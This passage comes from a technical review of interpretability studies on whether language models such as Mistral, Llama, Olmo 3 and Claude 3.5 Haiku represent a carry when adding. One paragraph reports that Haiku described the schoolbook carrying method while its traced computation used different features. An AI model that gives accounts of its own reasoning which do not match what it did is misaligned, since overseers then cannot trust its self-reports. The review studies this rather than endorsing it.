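The heads could still deliver a finished carry of length 1, since both tens digits are available once the model has read the second one, but a result in the paper's appendix makes this less likely. Peixu and colleagues repeated the value swap with pairs in which neither sum has a carry, and found similar heads and no significant difference in the results. If the value vectors held a finished carry, this swap would replace a 0 with a 0 and change nothing.

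The result would be easier to explain if the head delivered digits. Neither 34 + 12 = 46 nor 31 + 17 = 48 has a carry. But if the value vector for the 7 in the second sum replaces the one for the 2 in the first, the head delivers a 4 and a 7, which add to 11. The first digit of the answer should then rise from 4 to 5.

On this reading, the network works out the carry only after the heads have brought the digits to the last token. Two-dimensional maps of the hidden states at that token fit this. In Llama 2, sums with and without a carry are mixed after layer 12 but separated after layer 13, which contains one of the two main heads. In Mistral, they are separated after layer 17, which also contains a main head.

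Replacing the output of early MLP layers also changed the answer. In a test on 100 samples, most of this effect disappeared when Peixu and colleagues held the two main heads at their original values, so the early layers influence the answer largely through these heads. The early layers could be preparing a cleaner record of each digit or something closer to a column sum.

Llama 3 8B, which writes a three-digit answer as one token, finishes moving information between tokens at a similar depth. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, switched off all attention from a given layer onward. Accuracy on three-digit sums fell to about zero when this started at layer 17, but stayed at 99.9% or more when it started at layer 18.

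### Addition without the heads

To remove what the heads contribute, Peixu and colleagues set their attention weights on the two relevant digits to zero. The models then mostly fell back on adding each column's digits modulo 10 and ignored any incoming carry. For 147 + 293, the two procedures give:

| Column | Digits | Full addition | Each column modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 3 | 10: write 0, carry 1 | 0 |
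| Tens | 4 + 9 | 4 + 9 + 1 = 14: write 4, carry 1 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4: write 4 | 3 |
| Answer | | 440 | 330 |

On 500 sums with a carry of length 1, the output reverted to this carry-free addition in 97.8% of cases for Mistral, 98.3% for Llama 2 and 99.4% for Gemma. Almost all the other cases were mistakes in the column addition itself. Nearly every wrong digit was the one that the column rules predict for a carry of 0, whereas general damage to the network would have produced a scatter of wrong digits. Swapping the digit-position circuits in Llama 3 8B gave less clear-cut results.

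The percentages are just as high for carries of length 4 and 10, but they mean less there because pretrained models often miss long carries even without any intervention, and their usual mistake is to write the carry-free digit.

Removing these heads shows that the model needs their output to carry. However, removal would have the same effect whether the heads deliver a carry or two digits. If the 4 and the 9 never reach the last token, later layers lack the information they need to add 1 to the hundreds.

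### From 2% to 38% on 20-digit sums

Peixu and colleagues also used the heads to repair carries. Before the model writes each digit, a program outside the model inspects the columns to the right and adjusts the attention weights from the last token:

- If the next column adds to 8 or less, the program sets the weights on its two digits to zero.
- If the column adds to 10 or more, the program sets these weights to the values that the causal analysis found for carries of that length.
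- If the column adds to nine, the program moves right until it reaches a column that does not, and then applies one of the two rules above to that column's digits. If the nines continue to the end of the number, it sets the weights to zero.

The intervention does not change the model's own weights. The next table gives the share of random sums that the model gets entirely right before and after the intervention. The 2% reported for Mistral in the abstract is 2.98% in the detailed results.

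| Digits per number | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after | Gemma-7B, before | Gemma-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 72.5% | 7.7% | 15.5% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 38.2% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| 30 | 0.05% | 14.1% | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 0% | 4.6% | 0% | 0.4% |

A 20-digit answer is correct only if every digit is. If errors on different digits were independent, Mistral's improvement would correspond to a rise in per-digit accuracy from about 84% to 95%.

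For Llama 2, accuracy on six-digit sums rose from 36.3% to 66.3%, but accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 95.5% to 94.2%. The paper gives conflicting figures for ten-digit sums, with accuracy rising from 4.1% to 15.5% in one table and from 0.04% to 3.73% in another.

The outside program does the hard part of carrying, following the nines as far as necessary to find out whether a carry is due, so the results don't show that Mistral has a working 20-digit carry mechanism that only needs to be triggered. Even with that help, Mistral got 62% of the 20-digit sums wrong. Peixu and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to misaligned columns, where the model adds digits from different places, and note that the intervention doesn't improve column addition either.

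The repair shows that attention to the right digits can restore carries that the model would otherwise miss. But the program always steers the model toward the true carry. Testing for a carry variable would require steering the model to carry in a sum where no carry is due.

### New heads after fine-tuning

Peixu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama 2 7B, not Mistral. They trained all the weights on a mixture of 30% sums with carries of chosen lengths, 30% comparable sums without carries, and 40% random sums of numbers with up to 80 digits.

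Both models kept the old mechanism for carries of length 1 and 2 and developed a second one for longer carries. In 233331 + 366671 = 600002, a carry starts where 3 + 7 makes 10 and then passes through three columns that add to nine. When the fine-tuned Gemma is about to write the leading 6, a new "target head" attends to that 7, four columns to the right. Another new head, the "detection head", works before the equals sign and copies each digit of the first number to the position of the matching digit in the second. Peixu and colleagues guess that this helps the model determine which columns add to more than nine. Switching off the detection head also disrupted the target head's attention.

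The table gives Gemma-2-2B's accuracy after training on carries of up to length 10.

| Heads removed | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 4 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| Detection head | 100% | 100% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Target head | 100% | 100% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Both | 100% | 99.5% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Random heads | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 90.5% |

Removing either or both heads in Llama 2 gave similar results, with 40% to 45% accuracy on the longer carries. All these test sums need a carry, so a model that never carried would score close to zero. Scores around one half suggest that the models still allowed for a carry but could no longer predict whether one would occur.

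Accuracy fell sharply for carries longer than any in the training data, and at length 12 no head still had a significant effect in the causal analysis. The heads in the new mechanism resulted from training on unusually many long carries, so they are not evidence of what pretraining alone produces.

### A swap on the heads' output

Two of the experiments on pretrained models come close to the strict test. The value swap copies an internal state from one sum into another, as the test requires, but what it copies seems to be a digit. Removal gives the right digit for a carry of 0 almost every time, but it cannot set the carry to 1. Neither experiment shows that a researcher can set the carry to either 0 or 1 and get the predicted answer.

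A more direct experiment would copy the combined output of heads 17:25 and 20:30 from a source problem into a base problem at the last token, just before Mistral writes the hundreds digit. The base could be 347 + 231 = 578 and the source 162 + 174 = 336, where the tens digits add to 13. If the swap transfers only the carry, Mistral should write 6 instead of 5. With the roles reversed, it should write 2 instead of 3. The later digits would need a separate check with the correct first digit filled in.

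Success in both directions would make the heads' output a much stronger candidate for a carry variable, though the heads could produce the same changes by delivering two digits. Repeating the value swap on carry-free pairs and recording how often the model writes the higher digit could separate the two explanations. If the heads deliver only digits, the place to look for a carry is the hidden state at the last token slightly later in the network, where the digits could already have been added.

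Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, did a swap of this kind in a small transformer that they had trained only on multiplication. They copied the hidden state just before an answer digit between problems whose column sums matched but whose incoming carries differed. In one column, the digit shifted by exactly the difference between the carries in 95% to 100% of cases. They point out that, because the column sums matched, the state could hold either the carry or the column's total with the carry already added. The pair proposed for Mistral can distinguish these possibilities because its hundreds digits add to 5 in the base and 2 in the source. The model would write 3 if the swap copied the total and 6 if it copied the carry.

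## Attempts to change the carry in Olmo 3

Dalton tried to set the carry to 0 and to 1, and checked each time for one exact answer. The model was Olmo 3 7B Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference tuning, it learns to favour the better of two responses, and in reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for answers that a program can check. The institute published the model as it stood after each stage, so Dalton could compare the supervised, preference-tuned and final checkpoints.

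Each prompt asked the model to add two numbers of two, four or six digits, and either to give only the answer or to solve the problem step by step. On 100 sums of two- or four-digit numbers, the supervised checkpoint got 99% right and the final one 98% when they answered directly. These networks must therefore handle carries internally in some way, but Dalton made most of the interventions inside written solutions.

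### Long carries and misleading digits

Dalton tested 128 sums of each length. Half were random, and the rest came in four groups of 16: no carry, one isolated carry, a carry through every column, and digits that suggest a long cascade without producing one. The checkpoints did best on the full-length carries (96.8% to 100%) and worst on the misleading patterns (65.6% to 73.8%).

This is an odd result for a model that passes a carry from column to column, but the groups may contain very few different sums. While searching the post-training data for the test sums, Dalton found that only 98 of the 128 at each length were distinct. Two groups that each repeated a single sum 16 times would produce exactly this number. One of the four-digit test sums was 9999 + 1 = 10,000, which random sampling would almost never pick, and it also occurs in the training data. If the full-length carries were mostly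 sums like this one, the high score may only show that the model has memorized them.

Dalton also asked for the digits of the answer in reverse order, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9% for the final checkpoint and from 81.6% to 22.7% for the supervised one. This order should suit a model that adds by column, because it could write each digit as soon as it had the incoming carry. The drop shows that these models can't easily adapt their method, whatever it is, to work from right to left. It doesn't rule out column addition, because the two conditions used different sums and the format is unfamiliar.

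### Probes with few training sums

Dalton trained a separate linear probe for each column, layer and place in the text. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the 32 layers, on the 116 test sums for which both checkpoints finished their written solutions. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

| Probe target | Place in the text | Baseline | Supervised | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
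| Incoming carry | End of the prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Incoming carry | Two thirds through the reasoning | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Incoming carry | Digits of the final answer | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |
| Outgoing carry | End of the prompt | 54.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Outgoing carry | Two thirds through the reasoning | 54.8% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| Outgoing carry | Digits of the final answer | 54.8% | 74.9% | 72.2% |
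| Answer digit | End of the prompt | 25.2% | 22.8% | 22.7% |
| Answer digit | Two thirds through the reasoning | 25.2% | 19.4% | 20.6% |

The carry scores are well below the 95% or more that Yan's probes reached in Llama 3 8B, but Yan trained on 800 sums per carry. Dalton had 192 for the supervised checkpoint and 125 for the final one, because that checkpoint often failed to finish longer solutions. Only 17 of those 125 sums had six digits, and the scores for the two highest columns depend entirely on them. A linear probe on Olmo 3 7B has a weight for each of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. With so few examples, it can fit almost any labelling of its training sums, so it may learn a direction that has little to do with the carry.

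For the same reason, the low scores for answer digits don't show that the digits are missing from the hidden state. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) made sets of word problems that were identical except for one digit. Probes trained on the differences between their hidden states at the end of the prompt recovered the digit in 79% to 96% of cases, depending on the model, showing that it was present. Ordinary probes, which saw one problem at a time, never got above 52%, even with 45,000 training questions.

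Ordinary probes did much better on bare sums, where they read the digits of both numbers with 96% to 100% accuracy. Dalton's prompts resemble bare sums, but the written solutions are as varied as word problems. Two thirds of the way through, one solution may be adding the tens column while another is restating the question. This variation could explain why the carry scores there are so close to the baseline.

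The scores at the end of the prompt also vary little with depth. For the supervised checkpoint, accuracy on the incoming carry was between 65.5% and 77.4% in every layer. If the network computed the carry partway through, accuracy should rise at that point, as it did in Llama from about layer 14. The lack of such a rise suggests that Dalton's probes detected something cruder than the carry, such as whether the digits are generally large.

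### Pushing along the probe's direction

Dalton then used the probes for the incoming carry to change the hidden state h:

h′ = h + (μ − uᵀh) u

Here u is the unit vector in the probe's direction, uᵀh is the position of the state h along u, and μ is the average position along u of training states with the opposite carry. The formula moves h to μ along u and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged.

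The test used 73 sums with two or four digits that both checkpoints solved. Dalton applied the push in layer 16 or 24, at the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the reasoning, or at the last token of the reasoning. Dalton then measured how much the push changed the log probability of the answer with the opposite carry, relative to that of the original answer. As a control, Dalton pushed the state equally far along three random directions at right angles to u.

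Compared with these controls, the push changed the log probability of the predicted answer by 0.004 nats for the supervised checkpoint (95% interval −0.003 to 0.012) and by −0.002 nats for the final one (−0.009 to 0.005). An increase of 0.004 nats (natural log units) multiplies the answer's probability by 1.004, and even the top of the supervised checkpoint's interval multiplies it by only 1.012.

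The push had no useful effect, but this is stronger evidence about the direction than about the carry, because the direction comes from the same small training sets. The setting may also have been too narrow. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) studied a vision-language model that judged whether things were above or below one another. It found that the best direction for decoding was not the best one for changing the answer, and that intervening in a band of layers worked far better than in any single layer. According to *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), researchers have documented similar gaps between decoding and steering in several domains.

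Even a well-estimated direction would fail if a carry moves the state differently for each digit. On a circle of ten digits, like those Levy and Geva found in Llama, the step from 2 to 3 is exactly opposite to the step from 7 to 8. The ten steps average to zero, so no single vector can add 1 to every digit.

Wen and colleagues describe a related pattern in the last layer of Qwen3-4B. States with the same column sum form a strand that runs from one answer digit to the next as the incoming carry grows. For example, if the digits of a column add to 1, the strand passes through the answer digits 1, 2 and 3 for carries of 0, 1 and 2. Position along the strand changes smoothly with the carry potential, a continuous estimate that they propose in place of a whole-number carry. If Olmo works similarly, a clean switch between 0 and 1 may be the wrong thing to look for.

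Dalton suggests that the carry may have a non-linear representation and cites *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), which found the days of the week on a loop in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving a hidden state in a straight line from one day to another made probability jump between days that were not neighbours, while moving it along the loop took the model through the days in order. However, these jumps occurred between the endpoints, and a carry has only two values, so there is no reason to stop a push halfway. Curvature is a better explanation for Dalton's result if each digit needs its own push, as on the digit circle.

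### Swaps between matched sums

For the next two interventions, Dalton built pairs of sums in which only one sum carries into a chosen column. One pair is 2146 + 3231 = 5377 and 2149 + 3238 = 5387. The units digit is 7 in both answers, but only the second sum has a carry into the tens column. Giving the first sum the second's carry should change its tens digit from 7 to 8 and leave the rest of the answer the same.

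Dalton excluded columns in which the new carry would also change the outgoing carry. Otherwise, a wrong answer could mean either that the new carry had not reached the column or that the model had failed to update the outgoing carry. Only one digit should change, so a change in any other digit counts as damage. However, even a perfect score would not show that the model updates the next carry. A swap that does nothing scores 0% on these pairs, compared with 25% on the benchmark for two-digit addition.

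The first method was boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretability at Scale*. Ordinary DAS needs the researcher to choose how many directions to swap. The boundless version learns the number by giving every rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1:

h_new = Rᵀ [(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source]

R is the learned rotation, m is the list of weights, and ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The weights are close to 1 up to a learned boundary and close to 0 beyond it. Training steadily sharpens the transition until the method either swaps each coordinate completely or leaves it unchanged.

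Wu and colleagues showed that the method can find yes-or-no variables in a model of this size. They asked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, whether a price lay between two bounds. Swapping the variables that represented "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound" gave an interchange accuracy at least as high as the model's 85% accuracy on the task. Random rotations gave about 50%.

Dalton trained the method on 1,024 pairs of four-digit sums, used 256 to choose the settings, and tested it on 64 others. Dalton searched layers 7, 15, 23 and 31 and chose layer 7 for both checkpoints.

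| Measure | Supervised | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates swapped, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Predicted answer on the 256 tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Predicted answer on the 64 test pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

In principle, a carry of 0 or 1 needs only one dimension, so a search that ends up swapping half of the hidden state has not isolated the carry. The swap still sometimes worked at the final checkpoint, where the target digit changed in nine of the 64 pairs and the whole answer was as predicted in eight (12.5%). With so few pairs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 23%.

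The second method was activation patching, which copies whole hidden states. Dalton first screened 31 layers on 16 problems, patching stretches of one, two or eight tokens, and chose layer 27 and the eight tokens just before the target column as the main setting. Patching there never produced the predicted answer on 64 new pairs, although a true success rate of up to about 5% could also give that result. The average effect on the target digit was −0.006 nats for the supervised checkpoint and −0.016 for the final one.

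The same patch did have some effect on solutions the models wrote themselves. It raised the log probability of the predicted digit by 0.21 to 0.38 nats, which increases its probability by 23% to 46%. Only 15 pairs were suitable for this test, and the effect on the complete answer was much smaller, so Dalton treats the result as exploratory.

### A carry already in the text

The prompts may explain these failures. In the DAS experiment, the model had to continue a prepared solution that spelled out every completed column. For 2146 + 3231, the first line would give the units as 6 + 1 + carry 0 = 7, followed by an instruction to write 7 and carry 0. Dalton tried the swap both after this line and just before the model calculated the tens. At the second place, the text also included the sentence "The carry into the tens column is 0." The search selected the second place for both checkpoints.

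The text therefore contained the carry twice before the swap, along with the digits that determine it. Changing one hidden state leaves the earlier tokens intact, so attention heads can copy the 0 from them when the model writes the next line. Patching probably had the same problem if it used the same layout. Patching eight tokens would cover most of the last sentence, but the line for the units would still end with a carry of 0.

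Merin showed this effect in Qwen2.5-7B on problems where the model first works out a number b and then uses it. Merin replaced the full hidden state at the end of the equation for b. In a small check of 40 pairs where the solution went on to repeat the equation, replacing the state from layer 12 onward never changed the value of b that the model wrote. In a shorter format without the repetition, the replacement changed the value in 96% of pairs.

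Layer 27 may also have been too late to patch. *All for One* found that Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers like Olmo, kept nearly all its accuracy on sums of three numbers when the last token could read the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16. In Merin's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the state at a digit's token after layer 22 of 28 changed the answer as predicted in 40% to 70% of pairs. One layer later, it did so in at most 2%. If Olmo gathers its information at a similar depth, a patch at layer 27 changes the earlier tokens after the model has read them. Dalton screened earlier layers, but comparing 93 combinations of layer and length on 16 problems could easily have missed a better one.

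Other parts of the network can also compensate for an intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that these backup components usually make up for only part of the loss, about 70% in one study, so backup alone would weaken the effect of a patch without removing it. But a written carry can replace the lost information completely. A carry spread over more than eight tokens could also survive both interventions.

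A swap known to work under similar conditions would help narrow down the explanation. Merin provides one for a different task, in which Qwen2.5-7B is given a city and names the capital of its country without ever writing the country. At the city's token, replacing the part of the hidden state that represents the country with another country's changed the answer to that other country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last token of the prompt, the same replacement had no effect, even though a simple readout identified the country there in 92% to 100% of cases from layer 12 onward. Replacing the whole state there also had no effect at any layer up to 20.

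A linear swap can find an unwritten value in a model of this size, but it can also fail at a token where the value is perfectly readable. None of Dalton's interventions reliably changed the carry, which could mean that the model has no carry variable or that the swap was made in the wrong place. For addition without written steps, the only evidence comes from the push at the end of the prompt, which relied on a poorly trained probe.

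### Hiding and editing written carries

Dalton also tested whether the model uses the carries in its written solutions. He used a method from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) that prevents all later tokens from attending to a chosen statement. The final checkpoint solved 192 four-digit sums in writing, and 51 of the solutions had a suitable carry. All three checkpoints then continued from the same partial solutions, and Dalton counted how often the digit in the affected column changed.

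Hiding a statement that uses a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", changed the digit only slightly more often than hiding a random statement. The model could still find the carry in the preceding statement, which usually gives the digit to write and the digit to carry. Dalton also hid both statements, which changed the final checkpoint's digit significantly more often than hiding two random statements. For the supervised checkpoint, the difference was within the margin of error.

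The effect on the complete answer was larger. The next table gives the share of correct answers:

| Checkpoint | Nothing hidden | Random pair hidden | Both carry statements hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| Preference-tuned | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests that the figures come from 28 sums instead of 51. The final checkpoint would then have solved 15 with the carry statements hidden and 22 with a random pair hidden, a difference of 25 percentage points. The margin of error is roughly 24 points if the two sets of results are independent. The supervised checkpoint scored 32 points below its own control, so the table is not evidence that later training made the model more dependent on written carries. Dalton likewise found no significant difference between these two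 checkpoints.

Some of the damage may be unrelated to the carry. Hiding both statements also changed digits in other columns and made the later checkpoints less likely to finish their solutions. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the method forces a model to process information unlike anything in its training.

The checkpoints rely heavily on written work in general. Dalton gave the supervised and final checkpoints ten sums that both could solve directly, each with a complete solution that had a wrong answer. The supervised checkpoint repeated all ten wrong answers, and the final one repeated seven.

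Editing a written carry is a more specific test than hiding it. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) edited carries written by Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they had fine-tuned to write out multiplication steps. In 8493 × 7 = 59,451, the units give 3 × 7 = 21, so the carry is 2. When they changed the written carry to 4, the model continued with 59,471. The tens digit rose by two and the other digits stayed the same, as the schoolbook method predicts.

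The written carry thus acted as a carry variable in this example, but the model did not always use it. In another problem, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 in the part that multiplied 7967 by 1. The model changed the next digit accordingly but still gave 7967 as the product, apparently because it had learned to copy a number when multiplying it by 1.

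## Ways to reach the right answer without a carry

A network can add correctly without a carry variable. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the exact last digit of a sum and an estimate of the sum that is off by less than 5 are enough to determine it.

In 36 + 59, the last digits, 6 and 9, give a total that ends in 5. If a rough estimate puts the total near 92, the closest number ending in 5 is 95. The units column carries in this sum, but this method gets the right tens digit without working out a carry and adding it to 3 + 5.

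The estimate can be crude. Rounding each number to the nearest multiple of five changes it by at most 2, so the rounded total is off by at most 4. Rounding to the nearest ten is too coarse, because 40 + 60 = 100, which is halfway between 95 and 105.

The method gets harder as numbers grow, because the estimate must still be within about five of the total. An error of five is about 5% of 95, about 0.5% of 950, and one part in two billion of a total near ten billion. An estimate that is 3% off, like 92 for 95, leads to the wrong answer once the total passes about 165. If the network knew the last two digits exactly, the estimate would only have to be within 50. But the tens digit depends on the carry from the units, so the network would need some other way to get that digit.

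### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found this kind of split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million "features" replace the MLP neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret than neurons. They then traced which features contributed to the answer to "calc: 36+59=". To learn what a feature responds to, they recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

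Two paths lead to the answer:

- **Rough size:** a feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for totals near 92.
- **Last digit:** a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 activates one for adding a 6 to a 9 in the last place, which activates one for totals that end in 5.

Together, the two paths favour 95. Lindsey and colleagues call the middle step in each path a lookup table feature and conclude that Haiku has memorised the addition table for single digits.

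The middle step is needed because a single feature can't pick out totals of exactly 5 in one step. A feature adds up weighted inputs and becomes active above a threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums contain the same four inputs. Detecting a carry is easier. If the inputs record the size of each digit, a single feature only has to check whether they add to ten or more, so a carry would not have been too hard for Haiku to compute.

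Interventions by the same team support the split. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, and suppressing those for a number ending in 9 changed it from 95 to 91. The team cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits, but both answers stayed in the nineties.

The feature for 6 + 9 also contributes to tasks that don't look like addition. In one prompt, Haiku had to complete the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The right year is 1995, or 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

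The feature controls the last digit, but the swap can't show whether it also supplies a carry. Both 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 carry, so the tens digit should be 9 either way. Swapping in a feature for 1 + 2, which doesn't carry, would be more informative, because the year should become 1993 if the feature supplies only the last digit and 1983 if it also supplies the carry.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But when they traced how it produced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Its explanation is therefore not evidence of an internal carry.

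The trace also doesn't prove that Haiku has no carry. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A carry could be in the part of the model that their copy doesn't reproduce.

### Votes from many neurons

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes a looser version of the same idea, mainly in Llama 3 8B. The test problems applied the four basic operations to numbers up to 300 and had answers that fit in one token. A few attention heads and the MLP layers together accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the later layers, which produce the answer, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough to keep this figure high.

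For each operation, 91% of these 3,200 neurons fitted at least one simple rule, meaning that the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. Some neurons respond to a range, such as totals from 240 to 270. Others respond to a remainder, such as a first number that leaves 2 when divided by 5, or to a digit pattern, such as a total with a 6 in the tens place.

Many of the neurons that respond to the total raise the scores of all the numbers that fit their rule. Each has a small effect, but the effects add up. As an illustration, suppose that four such neurons are active for 36 + 59 and that each gives one vote to every number that fits:

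| Candidate | From 70 to 100 | From 90 to 120 | Multiple of 5 | Odd | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 94 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 105 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The overlap between two wide ranges gives the tens digit, and the two remainders determine the last digit. None of the four neurons represents a carry.

To test whether the model depends on these rules, the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on other problems. The remaining rules presumably kept it from falling further. The problems that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the errors. But the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was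 slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

None of the listed rules is "the units digits add to ten or more", so a neuron that responded to this would probably be among the 9%, or about 290 neurons, that fitted no rule. The researchers inspected unmatched neurons by hand and found no clear patterns. Their plots show a neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, and a carry neuron would appear as a regular grid of small triangles. The researchers would probably have noticed a clear case, but could have missed a carry spread over many neurons.

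### Numbers as positions on dials

A related account describes numbers as combinations of waves. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260. They found that its hidden states contain Fourier features, which rise and fall regularly as the number increases. A wave with a period of 2 separates odd from even numbers, one with a period of 10 depends only on the last digit, and waves with long periods track the number's approximate size.

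They then filtered out either the short waves, with periods of about 10 or less, or the long ones:

| Waves removed | From the MLP layers | From the attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 99.7% |
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

Filtering out long waves in the MLP layers made the model's answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Filtering out short waves in the attention layers caused errors smaller than 6. Filtering could therefore disrupt the model's calculation of the answer's size without disrupting its calculation of the last digit, or the reverse.

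Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, turned this into a proposal for how three pretrained models add numbers from 0 to 99. The models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden state for a number a is approximately a fixed matrix times a list of nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair works like a dial whose pointer returns to the same place every T numbers. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so they call the structure a generalised helix. To test it in GPT-J, they ran a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the nine-value version of the right one. At best, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state and 3.09 for a polynomial fit.

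To add two numbers, the network turns each dial by both numbers. On the dial with a period of 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4. Together they make 342 degrees, the position of 95. The pointer gives the last two digits at once and moves from 89 to 90 exactly as it moves from 88 to 89, so there is no separate tens digit that needs a carry.

For 47 + 85 = 132, the angles add to 475.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 115.2 degrees, and the pointer ends at 32. The dial doesn't show the full turn, so the linear part must supply the missing hundred, for which an estimate to within 50 is enough.

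In principle, the 100-unit dial could handle sums below 100 alone, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error gives the wrong answer. On the 10-unit dial they are 36 degrees apart. If the short dials determine the last digit, the pointer on the 100-unit dial only needs to be within five units, or 18 degrees, of the correct position. This is the same method as in the 92-and-5 example.

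Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested how well GPT-J could add using only the size of the numbers. A line closely fit its hidden states for the numbers from 0 to 99 (R² = 0.997). Yet adding along this line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

They could not isolate the step that combines two dials into one. The helix for the total also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method.

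In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama adds numbers from 1 to 100, and traced most of the layer 18 MLP's contribution to 28 of its neurons, or 0.2%. Removing these neurons cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group helps determine the total modulo its period. Removing the two neurons with a period of 2 shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

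Llama uses the same neurons for calendar questions. It works out "six months after August" as 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied this hidden total into an ordinary sum, the model often answered 14 but sometimes 114. Dials would produce this error because their six periods all divide 100 evenly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every dial.

They also used DAS, the method that had reached at most 65% for the carry in the same model. With 16 directions, it transferred the whole total with close to 100% interchange accuracy after layer 18. A total is easier to transfer than a carry because it is nearly the finished answer, but the result still shows that DAS can find a value that Llama uses in addition.

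### Carry swaps and columns that add to nine

All these accounts predict that a search for a carry will find something else. Suppose that a network gets 95 for 36 + 59 from an accurate size and a last digit, whether it stores them as ranges or on dials. A researcher then copies a value from a sum without a carry:

| Copied into 36 + 59 | From 31 + 52 = 83 | From 21 + 42 = 63 |
|---|---|---|
| A carry of 0, if the network had one | 85 | 85 |
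| The size | 85 | 65 |
| The last digit | 93 | 93 |
| The whole total | 83 | 63 |

With the first source, copying the size gives the same result as copying a carry, because the tens digits of the two sums match. With the second source, the results differ. The carry swaps in Llama 3.1 8B failed on random pairs and fit this pattern, but copying the finished answer would also produce it.

Another result is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the method. When a swap of the units circuit in Llama 3 8B changed the last digit of 578 to 2, answers like 572 gained more probability than 582, the closest number ending in 2. The voting account explains this better, because neurons that favour totals with a 7 in the tens place would keep the 7.

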